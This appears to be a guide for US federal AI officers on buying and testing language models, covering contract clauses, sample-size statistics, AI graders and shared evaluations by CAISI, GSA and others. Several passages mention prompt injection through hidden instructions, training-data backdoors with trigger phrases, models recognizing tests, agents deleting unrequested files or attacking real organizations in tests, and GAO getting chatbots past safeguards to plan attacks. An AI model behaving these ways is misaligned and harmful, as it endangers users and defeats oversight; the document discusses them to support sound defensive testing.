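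The Defense Department also used agreements outside the normal purchasing rules, including some with ceilings of $200 million for four AI companies. These agreements can be faster and attract companies that dislike government paperwork, but GAO had previously found that they could reduce accountability and transparency. For a model that needs close monitoring, that risk outweighs the benefits.

Officials at all five agencies reported the same six kinds of difficulty: finding experts, securing rights to data, slow purchasing, writing requirements, testing, and predicting costs. The auditors picked the problems that most agencies had raised and then checked them with the rest. That makes the agreement a little less striking, since few officials would deny needing more experts. Still, the examples are specific. At Veterans Affairs, staff buying a tool for benefits claims struggled to write criteria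 for comparing vendors because they lacked technical expertise.

NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests don't yet exist because AI services are too varied and complex. Each agency therefore has to define good performance before it can put a standard in a contract. Officials on Maven, the Pentagon's image analysis program, couldn't hold vendors to account under early contracts because the requirements were vague. They later added performance measures and gave several vendors small trial contracts before buying more.

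GAO doesn't report how many of the 44 agreements included a right to test, notice of changes or access to logs. A count would show how much information agencies can already demand. GAO recommended that all four agencies start collecting lessons from their AI purchases, including useful contract clauses, and share them through a GSA repository. The agencies agreed. Officials had told the auditors they wanted vetted contract terms, and the GSA clause now gives them some.

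### Bulk deals and resellers

An officer may find that GSA has already negotiated the contract. GSA launched its OneGov program in April 2025 to buy technology for the whole government, and by August it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In October 2026 it signed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business (Konkel 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). That company's discounts on licenses and pilots run until September 30, 2028.

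These deals weaken a single agency's position because the main bargaining is over before the agency places an order. Suppose the benefits office wants 2,000 licenses and asks the vendor to keep the current model available for an extra 90 days. Agreeing may require the vendor to maintain an old version for one small customer, and it can refuse without losing the government-wide deal. The agency could go elsewhere, but it would lose the discount and perhaps wait many months for a new contract.

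The government as a whole may gain from negotiating through GSA. If GSA asks for notice of changes on behalf of every agency, a vendor that refuses risks losing far more than 2,000 licenses. One negotiation can also protect small agencies that have no AI specialist to write their terms. But any term GSA forgets will be missing for every agency that uses the contract, and a standard contract probably suits letter drafting better than benefits screening. Chief AI officers should tell GSA what they need before it renews a deal.

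OMB's advice on bulk buying is also mixed. In July 2025 it told agencies to consolidate more of their purchasing through GSA, but a footnote in M-25-22 suggests they could favor vendors that avoid bulk pricing and minimum spending requirements, since these can tie a customer to one company. Both pieces of advice are sensible, because a discount saves money now, but an agency that has trained its staff on one chatbot may find it hard to leave when the discount ends, even if the model's behavior has worsened.

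Resellers create a different problem, because the company that signs the contract may not control the model. In M-26-04, Vought acknowledges that an agency buying through an intermediary depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. A reseller that promises seven days' notice can't report a change the developer never mentioned. Under GSA's clause, the main contractor remains responsible, and a developer that processes government data as a subcontractor also takes on obligations. An officer should still ask to see the developer's written promise to the reseller before relying on it.

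### A clause for model updates

The GSA clause leaves room for a more specific promise about updates. For the benefits office's screening tool, an officer could propose something like this:

> The vendor will tell the contracting officer and the chief AI officer at least 30 days before it changes the model or its standing instructions, or retires the model. The notice will name the old and new versions, describe the change and known problems, and include the vendor's test results for both versions. During those 30 days the agency will keep using the old version and may test the new one on its own cases. If the new version fails the agreed test, the vendor will keep the old one available for another 90 days while it fixes the problem. The agency may end the order without penalty if the problem remains. For an urgent security fix, the vendor may make the change first and give notice within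 24 hours. The vendor will record the model version with every output, give the agency access to these records, and report serious failures that other customers have found. The agency may publish its test results after removing personal data and trade secrets.

The clause needs an "agreed test", which the two sides should settle before signing. Suppose they choose 1,000 old applications that caseworkers have already checked, and agree that the model may invent a figure in no more than ten. The current version does so in about five. A new version with the same error rate would fail by chance only slightly more than 1% of the time, so the vendor has little reason to call the test unfair.

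When the vendor announces an update, the officer has the program office run the 1,000 applications through the new version. The new version invents a figure in 18 of them. At 40,000 applications a year, the update would raise the number with invented figures from about 200 to about 720. The officer doesn't have to persuade the vendor that this is serious, because the new version has failed the test they agreed on. The office keeps the old version for up to 90 more days, and the officer has figures to show the program manager if the vendor can't fix the problem.

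With only the seven-day notice, the office might not learn of the update until caseworkers had used the updated model for a week. It might never hear about the update if the vendor believed the new model was better overall, as it could well be for other customers. The officer could still ask the agency to suspend the tool, but that would leave caseworkers without a replacement.

Vendors may reject parts of the clause, especially for a cheap chatbot that they update for all customers at once. In that case an officer should probably give up the extra 90 days first and keep the advance notice and the right to test. Employees can draft letters without a chatbot for a while, but the officer can't judge a change that nobody has reported.

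## Testing a model before deployment

Agencies usually can't look inside the models they buy, so they have to judge them by their outputs. OMB requires agencies to test high-impact AI before deploying it, in a way that reflects "expected real-world outcomes". An agency without access to the source code, model or data has to use another method. OMB's examples are sending queries to the AI service and observing the outputs, or giving evaluation data to the vendor and getting the results back.

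Querying the service directly, known as black-box testing, is usually better than having the vendor run the agency's tests. The agency sees every output and decides what counts as a failure, whereas a vendor might return only a summary or train its model on the test data.

OMB doesn't say how many cases to test. In a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense (2025) explains that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because their outputs are unpredictable and small changes in the input can alter them. A chief AI officer therefore has to choose a manageable set of cases and understand how much a good result on them proves.

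### A test a small team could run

Suppose the officer has one analyst and can borrow two experienced caseworkers for a week each to test the benefits office's screening tool. Before anyone sees an output, they should write down what the tool must not do. The list might include inventing an income figure, overlooking a document that changes the result, and obeying an instruction hidden in an attachment. A general requirement that the tool be accurate would be too vague to test. Each item also needs a limit, such as one invented figure per 100 applications and no obeyed hidden instructions. A team that sets the limits afterward will be tempted to accept whatever the tool scored, especially if the program manager is waiting to launch it.

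The test cases should be real applications. A random sample of 400 from last year would give a fair estimate of the ordinary error rate. The analyst could add 100 difficult ones, such as handwritten forms or applications from people with several part-time jobs, and report those results separately so they don't distort the overall rate. The caseworkers should also check last year's decisions before treating them as correct, since some will be wrong.

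Closed cases offer an inexpensive way to test a model because their solutions are already on file. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a test of a government agency's technical support assistant that used the real solutions to closed support tickets as the standard. For 95% of the sample, the assistant's top three sources included the ticket the testers had asked about. This showed that the search worked, but not how the assistant would handle a new problem, which has no solved ticket on file. To test that, a team should first remove the test cases from the assistant's documents.

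People who do the job should grade the outputs, because an analyst may not notice when a plausible sentence misstates the rules. Two caseworkers should grade independently, since their disagreements will often expose vague criteria. If each spends five minutes per output, grading 500 outputs takes about 83 hours of staff time.

Those hours are hard to find. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that an Agriculture Department IT official called human review of AI untenable after staff reductions. An office in this position has even more need to test a tool before launch, because fewer people will check its work afterward.

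The team should also run some cases several times. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same application could be rated "likely eligible" on Monday and "likely ineligible" on Tuesday. Running 50 applications five times each would show how often this happens. This test needs little grading because a computer can count how often the answer changed.

The analyst can also reorder the attachments, rephrase a job description or change only the applicant's name, and the answer should stay the same. Changing the name is an easy first check for uneven treatment. For a general chatbot, the analyst can ask a question neutrally and then ask it again with a mistaken theory attached. If the chatbot endorses the theory only when the user seems to believe it, it is flattering the user.

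Agencies should test the whole system, including the model's standing instructions, document search, filters and any connected tools. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for UK government bodies, covers both the model and the surrounding system, including data flows, integrations and the user interface. A model that does well with clean, pasted text can do badly with a pay stub garbled by a scanner. If the system can send letters, the test version should send them to a dummy mailbox.

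The caseworkers who will use the tool are part of the system too. The analyst could give them 40 outputs, four with known errors, and count how many of the errors they catch. If they miss three of the four, the program shouldn't rely on human review to fix the model's mistakes.

The team should repeat the test after each update, including a change to the standing instructions. Running the old and new versions on the same cases is more informative than comparing two overall scores. Suppose the two versions get the same result on 485 of 500 applications. Only the new version fails on 12 of the remaining 15, and only the old one fails on the other three. If the two were equally reliable, a split this bad for the new version would happen about 2% of the time. The analyst should withhold some cases from the contractor, because a tool that is repeatedly adjusted to pass the same 500 may barely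 improve on others.

### What a clean result proves

Small tests often miss failures that matter. If a tool fails on a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it handles *n* independent random cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The benefits tool in the earlier example invents a figure in one of every 200 documents, so a test of 100 documents would miss the problem about 61% of the time (0.995^100 ≈ 0.61). A test of 600 documents would miss it about 5% of the time.

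The same formula gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate when *n* tests produce no failures. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, *n* tests would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time. The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero.

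Suppose an agency's chatbot answers 200,000 queries a month:

| Tests with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |

A chatbot that passes 500 tests without a failure could still fail 1,200 times a month. Showing that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. At five minutes each, grading them once would take 2,500 hours, well over a year's work for one person. Whether 1,200 failures a month are tolerable depends on the use. Most people would accept that many clumsy sentences in draft letters, but not that many wrong filing deadlines.

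One failure in 500 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.6% to about 0.95%. If the vendor then fixes that failure, the team can't delete it from the count and claim 0.6% again, because that claim would need 500 new cases with no failures.

Researchers sometimes conclude too much from a small sample with no failures. *Agentic AI for Substance Use Education* (2026) reports that two experts graded 90 interactions with an educational chatbot and never both rated the same response below "adequate". The paper interprets this as suggesting that the system avoided catastrophic failures. But with no failures in 90 interactions, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/90, so the results are compatible with one bad answer in every 30. The count also leaves out any response that only one expert rated below "adequate".

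The 3/*n* bound holds only if the test cases are a random sample of the work the tool will do. Suppose a tenth of benefit applications are handwritten, and the tool misreads a fifth of those. A team that tests 500 typed applications may see no failures and report a bound of 0.6%. The real failure rate is at least 2%, or at least 800 of the office's 40,000 applications a year. Testing more typed applications could lower the reported bound, but it would still miss the failures on handwritten ones.

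Work also changes over time. A sample from last year may not include forms introduced by a new benefit rule, and employees find new uses for a chatbot once they have it.

The tests also need to be independent. Running 100 applications five times each gives 500 outputs but not 500 independent tests, because a confusing document will probably confuse the model every time. If failures depend entirely on the document, the team has effectively run 100 tests and the bound is 3%. Testing reworded versions of the same question creates the same problem.

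Testing protects small groups of applicants much less than the overall figure suggests. If 50 of the 500 applications are in Spanish and the tool handles all of them correctly, the upper bound on its error rate for Spanish applications is 6%. Comparing groups takes even more cases. A team needs about 1,100 from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 4% and 2%. Most small teams can't grade that many, which is another reason to try changing only the names on applications.

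### Tests that agencies have published

Agencies have published few of their language model tests in any detail. The CIO Council's *AI in Action* reports that by the end of 2024, agencies had completed independent evaluations of more than 70% of the AI uses that could affect people's rights or safety. Few of the results seem to be public. GAO reports, without giving scores, that the General Services Administration runs performance tests on leading models for USAi, its chatbot platform for agencies, partly to see whether new versions justify their higher prices.

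The best-documented recent tests come from the Department of Veterans Affairs, which examined "ambient scribes", tools that record a medical appointment and draft the clinical note. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* (Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-day stress test of two scribes in February 2025, before clinical deployment. Sixteen specialists examined actors playing patients at the department's simulation center while both scribes recorded. To make some visits harder, the researchers added a translator, a family member or noisy interruptions.

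The specialists then rated the notes on ten qualities, and the average across 82 ratings was 36.2 out of 50. Thoroughness scored lowest, and freedom from invented facts averaged 3.5 out of 5. Specialists described fabricated physical examination findings and diagnoses that sounded more certain than the evidence justified. One note recorded no allergies when nobody had asked about them, which is a dangerous kind of error because the next doctor has no reason to doubt it.

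Ratings were highest in neurology and lowest in cardiology, though with so few specialists the difference could have been chance. The specialists' reasons are more useful than the scores. Neurologists spend much of a visit talking, which suits a tool that works from conversation. Cardiologists rely on earlier scans and blood tests, and neither scribe had access to medical records. A test of the language model alone would probably have missed this difference between specialties.

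The study had no human-written notes for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether 36.2 is a poor score or a normal one for difficult visits. In April 2026, Ashok Reddy and colleagues published a second Veterans Affairs study that included this comparison. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the same recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

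The human notes scored higher than the AI notes in all five cases. The largest gap was for a patient with back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI notes averaged 20.3. HealthDay's *Lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* (2026) reports that the AI notes fell furthest behind on thoroughness, by 1.23 points on a five-point scale. According to the medical news outlet Federal Practitioner, two recordings had non-English accents, one had background noise, and one had speech through a medical mask. The gaps were wider in the recordings with noise or a mask.

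This is strong evidence that the tools wrote worse notes than people on these recordings. Each tool produced only five notes, too few to show much about rare errors. The study also didn't test notes that a clinician had corrected, which are the ones that should end up in a patient's record. Correction may help less than expected. Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University researcher who was not involved in the study, told Federal Practitioner that omissions are the most common error and are harder to spot than fabrications.

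The researchers couldn't interpret the results for specific vendors because of "contractual limitations", so an officer at another agency who wants to buy a scribe can't learn from the study which of the 11 tools to avoid, even though taxpayers paid for the test. A contractual right to publish results would have made the work much more useful.

An earlier Pentagon exercise instead used red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. More than 200 clinicians and health care analysts tested three popular language models in fall 2024, according to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). Defense One (2025) reported that the exercise covered summaries of clinical notes and a medical advice chatbot, and produced over 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases. Red teaming is a good way to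 discover what to test for, but this exercise doesn't give an error rate because the participants chose their questions to cause trouble.

### Using AI to grade the outputs

Expert time is the largest cost in most of these tests, so a small team will probably want another language model to do some of the grading. This works well for some tasks. In *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to computer break-ins, three AI graders and a human security expert followed the same detailed scoring guide. Their scores differed by at most one point on 98% of the items the expert checked, and the AI graders were slightly stricter.

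High agreement can also be misleading. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers are bad. A grader that approves everything agrees with the experts 98% of the time and catches nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A grader that approves everything has a kappa of 0 and a perfect grader has a kappa of 1. The AI graders in *SecRespond* reached 0.94.

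*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as graders, with about 541,000 judgments in total. On MT-Bench, where human experts had picked the better of two chatbot answers, the grader with the highest kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, matched the human choice 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Across all 21 models, raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points above kappa. Part of that gap may exist because the study left ties out of the raw figure. Still, an officer who hears that an AI grader "agrees with experts 85% of the time" should ask for its kappa.

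How well an AI grader performs seems to depend a great deal on the type of question. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench but 0.88 on JudgeBench, where the answers are objectively right or wrong. An AI grader is therefore better suited to checking whether an income figure appears in the application than to deciding whether a letter is tactful enough. The models tested date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better on both kinds of question.

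An AI grader can repeat the same judgment and still be wrong. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that an AI grader agreed with itself 86% of the time when it repeated a judgment, but different graders agreed with one another only 76% of the time. Two of the models that Norman and colleagues tested were almost perfectly consistent but strongly favored whichever answer appeared in a particular position. A team can reduce this position bias by having the model grade one answer at a time.

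AI graders may also favor text like their own. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that graders recognize and prefer their own writing, though *SecRespond* found little sign of it. An easy precaution is to use a grader from a different developer than the model being tested. The first paper also cites a study in which a panel of small models from different developers tracked human ratings better than one large model did.

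The scoring guide can cause as many errors as the grader. In the *RAGAL* test, the first version of the guide wrongly flagged good answers. After the developers corrected it, the grader gave most answers the middle grade and marked one field "true" every time. They concluded that each field in a grader's verdict needs its own check. Their grader ran on the agency's own computer, an arrangement worth considering when the test cases contain personal data.

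When an AI grades a model's answers, experts still have to check a sample of the grades. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a team building an educational chatbot. The team's teaching experts helped write the grading criteria, then disagreed with some of the AI's grades. According to validation studies reviewed in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026), adjusting the AI grader's instructions is no substitute for expert checks.

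For rare failures, AI grading works best as a filter for human review. Suppose a tool produces 10,000 outputs, of which 50 contain an invented figure. The AI grader catches 80% of the bad outputs and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. It catches 40 failures, misses 10, and wrongly flags 199 good outputs, so caseworkers read 239 outputs instead of 10,000.

Suppose an AI grader catches 80% of a model's failures and raises false alarms on 2% of its acceptable responses. If the model fails 0.5% of the time, the grader will flag 2.39% of responses, nearly five times the true failure rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) criticizes the common practice of treating an AI grader's verdicts as the truth, and proposes including the grader's error rates in the estimate. The simplest correction subtracts the false alarm rate from the flag rate, then divides by the difference between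 the catch rate and the false alarm rate. Here that gives (2.39 − 2) / (80 − 2), or 0.5%.

The correction is sensitive to small errors when failures are rare. If the team believed the false alarm rate was 2.3% instead of 2%, it would estimate a failure rate of about 0.1%. Measuring the false alarm rate that precisely would take thousands of expert-graded outputs, so a small team should use the AI grader to find failures, not to prove that they are rare.

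### Whether benchmark scores carry over

Vendors usually advertise scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. These scores seem to help an officer make a shortlist, but they don't seem to help much with predicting how a model would perform in a particular office.

Norman and colleagues' results on grading show that a model's rank on one benchmark sometimes, but not always, carries over to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the top three on all three benchmarks, so a very strong model may well be strong on a related task. But Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Most of the models had very similar scores on MT-Bench, so small differences produced large changes in rank. An agency choosing between two models a point apart on a benchmark should probably ignore the difference.

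Studies of AI medical scribes provide evidence closer to an agency's own work. The Veterans Affairs studies found mediocre notes, but *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* found that an AI scribe in an outpatient clinic slightly outscored clinicians, 37.1 to 34.6 out of 40. That comparison used only 18 pairs of notes, and the studies differed in their tools, visits and raters. The outpatient clinic's AI notes scored higher mainly for thoroughness and organization, and were slightly less accurate than the clinicians' notes. A tool can therefore get a higher total score while making more factual mistakes.

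Performance can also vary within one hospital department. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a comparison across 710 emergency visits in which AI notes were as good as human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children. A hospital that looked only at the adult results would have missed this difference.

The questions in public benchmarks may also be in the model's training data, which would let the model score well partly by reproducing answers it has already seen. An agency can avoid most of this problem by testing with its own unpublished case files, as long as the vendor doesn't keep them after the test.

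In March 2026 GSA and NIST promised other agencies evaluation guidelines and checklists, which may help them design their own tests. Outside evaluators such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's AI evaluation body, can also run tests that a small office can't. But a general evaluation won't include the benefits office's forms or standing instructions, so the officer would probably learn more about the screening tool by testing it on a few hundred of the office's own cases.

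### What a small test will probably miss

A test of 500 well-chosen cases is good at finding common errors. If a tool invents a figure in 2% of applications, the team will almost certainly see it. The test will also usually reveal a poor fit between the tool and the job, as it did with the cardiologists, and large differences in how the tool treats groups of people. These problems account for much of the harm an office tool could do, and an agency can find them with a few weeks of staff time.

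Rare actions by agents are much harder to find. Suppose an agent handles 50,000 tasks a month and, once in every 10,000 tasks, deletes a file that nobody asked it to delete. It would delete five files a month this way, but a test of 300 tasks would miss the problem 97% of the time. Agent tests also take longer, because each task can involve dozens of steps and the team has to check what the agent did as well as what it reported. The test environment may also lack whatever would prompt the bad action, such as a real colleague's password left in a shared folder.

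Some flaws appear only under conditions that a random sample won't contain. Someone who tampers with a model's training data can make it behave normally until a particular phrase appears. Last year's applications probably don't include that phrase, so the 3/*n* bound doesn't limit how often the model fails when it appears. Prompt injection poses a similar problem, because an attacker chooses the input and can keep trying until something works. The team should still test known tricks, because a tool that falls for one isn't ready, but a tool that passes these tests may still fall for a new trick.

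Recent models also often give signs of recognizing a test, which makes good results harder to trust.

Few agencies could afford to run 30,000 tests on every tool, so an officer shouldn't respond to these limits by demanding that many. It usually makes more sense to test for the common failures, restrict what the tool can do, and sample its outputs after deployment. The benefits office, for example, could keep the screening tool disconnected from the mail system. The tool could still misjudge an application, but it couldn't send the family a denial letter before a caseworker reviewed the file.

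## Evaluations the officer can borrow

Some questions about a model have the same answer at every agency that uses it. If an instruction hidden in an ordinary email can take over the model, the benefits office and the tax office both have a problem, and they don't need to discover it separately. The same is true of whether the model will help someone plan an attack, or whether someone tampered with its training so that a secret phrase changes its behavior. But only the benefits office needs to know how often the model misreads its handwritten applications.

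Suppose a thorough test for hidden instructions takes two specialists a month, or about 300 hours. If the 24 large agencies each ran it on the same chatbot, they would spend 7,200 hours, about four people's work for a year, to get nearly identical results. One shared test could take three times as long and still save most of that time. But an agency can borrow results only if someone else has tested the model and is willing to share them.

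### CAISI

CAISI, part of NIST, is the government's main evaluator of AI models. It is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, which is also the title of its NIST web page. Its job is to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security. It focuses on risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, not on invented facts or flattery.

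CAISI has better access to models than a civilian agency could easily negotiate. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to work with it in August 2024, MeriTalk reported, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. This is the right way to test whether a model could help build a weapon, but an agency buys the version with safeguards, which may behave differently.

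An officer can read very few of these evaluations. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing a Wall Street Journal story. In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, in a story carried by ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

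However, CAISI published assessments of at least three Chinese models after the June order, and NIST lists a newer draft guide, open for comment until February 22, 2027. The pause may cover only American models, though no official seems to have confirmed this. If so, officers can read about the models federal offices are least likely to use, but not the ones their employees use every day.

Evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's tests and give feedback through its TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security. An officer should check whether their agency has a member. A health or energy department might well have one, but a benefits agency probably doesn't.

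CAISI is also too small to take requests from dozens of agencies. The Associated Press called it tiny. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write CAISI into law, has said it probably needs close to $100 million a year (FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Its independence is also in question because officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)).

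For some agencies, it is more practical to run a test that CAISI's partners have designed. In October 2026, the AI training data supplier Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge a model's chemistry risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

### USAi and the council of chief AI officers

GSA is a better source of evaluations for everyday office work. Its USAi platform lets federal employees try models from several developers before their agency buys one. An officer could run 100 old cases through two or three models there and drop the worst model. The result would be preliminary because the test wouldn't cover the finished tool.

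GSA doesn't seem to have published the scores from its own tests of these models, but an officer whose agency uses USAi has good reason to ask for them and for the test questions. GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* reports that the platform began as a free service and that GSA now plans to charge for it. A fee may discourage the small agencies that most need somewhere to compare models.

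Under their March 2026 agreement, CAISI is to help GSA improve its tests. GSA expected help with choosing and interpreting benchmarks and with hands-on testing in real federal workflows. The two also plan to develop guidelines and checklists for other agencies and tools for measuring performance after deployment, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). This is the most promising arrangement for a chief AI officer, because it applies CAISI's expertise to ordinary government work. In early December 2026, however, NIST's list of CAISI publications did not appear to include the guidelines or checklists, but the agencies may have shared them privately with USAi customers.

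The Chief AI Officer Council, which OMB convenes, promotes shared tools and best practices across agencies, according to GovCIO Media. It will close five years after its creation unless OMB's director extends it. Templates are an obvious thing for the council to share. An impact assessment template, for example, can remind a small agency to ask about hidden instructions or the model's version, but someone still has to test the tool to answer those questions.

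The council may be more useful as a way to reach officers at other agencies. An officer who wants to buy a medical scribe could ask the Veterans Affairs officer which tools did badly in the department's study, though the department's contracts may limit what that officer can say.

### The White House's confidential reviews

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the order behind the June pause, on June 2, 2026. It also created a second testing program by directing officials to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to those models, under confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

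Officials finished the framework by August 1 and showed it to selected technology companies but did not publish it. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework focuses on the cybersecurity risks of the top American products and exempts open-weight models. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers criticized the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

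More than 25 organizations from the left and right then asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) relays their argument that secrecy favors the biggest developers because smaller ones have to guess at the rules. The group Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages through a records request and lawsuit, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says they revealed the framework only "very partly".

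The order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not mention sharing them with the civilian agencies that buy the models. An officer would probably need a security clearance and a good reason to see a classified result. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker. But the officer would only need to know whether the model an agency is about to connect to its network is a covered frontier model, since that would be a reason to limit the model's access. The vendor may be able to tell the officer.

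In October 2026 Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force on the government's AI strategy. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), so the report should be due in early February 2027. The other members GovCIO Media names are the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, and Scott Kupor, who wrote the August hiring memo. None of them is a chief AI officer. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian agencies' networks, is also missing (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

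The task force could help chief AI officers without running any tests, by recommending that agencies be given access to existing results. Clayton may soon have more direct influence over this. In November he was also due to take temporary charge of the White House cyber office, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That office's previous head was one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing.

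### What anyone can read

Developers' system cards, which agencies can request when they buy a language model, are the easiest evaluations to get. A good card covers several behaviors that CAISI's public reports leave out, such as invented facts and flattery. It may also show how much a model depends on the software around it. For example, Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 reported that the model resisted 71% of prompt injection attacks in a computer-use test without added safeguards and 89% with them. An agency that buys the model without those safeguards should expect a rate closer to 71%.

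The main weakness of a system card is that the developer chooses what goes into it. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported no results on security or safeguards for its GLM-5.2 model, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The company also placed the model's coding ability roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test whose questions are not public.

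Outside audits might make developers' reports more reliable. In September 2026, six American companies signed a voluntary White House commitment that includes independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. An officer could ask those companies for the audit reports when negotiating a contract.

The UK AI Security Institute has been more open than CAISI about American models. In August 2026 it reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked "real people and organizations" during its tests (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). An American officer can't order tests from the institute but can read its public reports, which are especially useful for learning about rare, unrequested actions by agents that a small test would miss.

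The institute also works with CAISI. In July 2026 the two tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into fully. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Reports on Chinese models can therefore include some information about American ones.

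Officers can also borrow from GAO, which published a test in November 2026 in which the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed to stop its investigators from developing detailed plans for attacks (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). This is a reason for an officer responsible for a chatbot on a public website not to rely on the developer's safeguards alone.

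### One evaluation, line by line

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 is a good example of an evaluation an agency can borrow. Few federal offices are likely to use that model, but CAISI ran many of the same tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Both developers have since released newer models.

| What CAISI tested | Result for GLM-5.2 | What an agency could use | What it would still have to test |
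|---|---|---|---|
| 31 public attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents | None succeeded | A reason to shortlist the model for reading outsiders' documents | Attacks hidden in its own forms, with its own tools connected |
| Attacks that an automated system adapted to the model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones | A warning that a persistent attacker may succeed | How much damage a hijacked tool could do |
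| 30 malicious cyber requests | Refused most | Some reassurance about a chatbot with many users | Whether it also refuses legitimate security work |
| 10 tasks that involve building software attacks | Never refused | A reason to limit the tools an agent can use | Whether the agency's own controls catch this |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more often than American models | A warning for health and research agencies | Whether scientists get useful answers to ordinary questions |
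| Rewriting programs in another programming language | 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5 | A rough ranking for coding assistants | The agency's own code |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4%, against 90.9% and 95.5% | Very little, because the scores are close | Whether it copies an income figure correctly |

The first row is the most relevant to the benefits office. CAISI had each model work as an agent in a simulated office, with made-up emails, calendars and documents. It tried four malicious tasks and chose the most effective public attack for each model in advance, as a real attacker would. This test is more demanding than anything a small team could improvise. But the assessment doesn't seem to give the number of scenarios, so an officer can't work out how high the true failure rate might be.

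CAISI did not test whether the model invents facts in summaries, flatters its users, or makes more errors for some groups than others. The benefits office would have to test for these itself.

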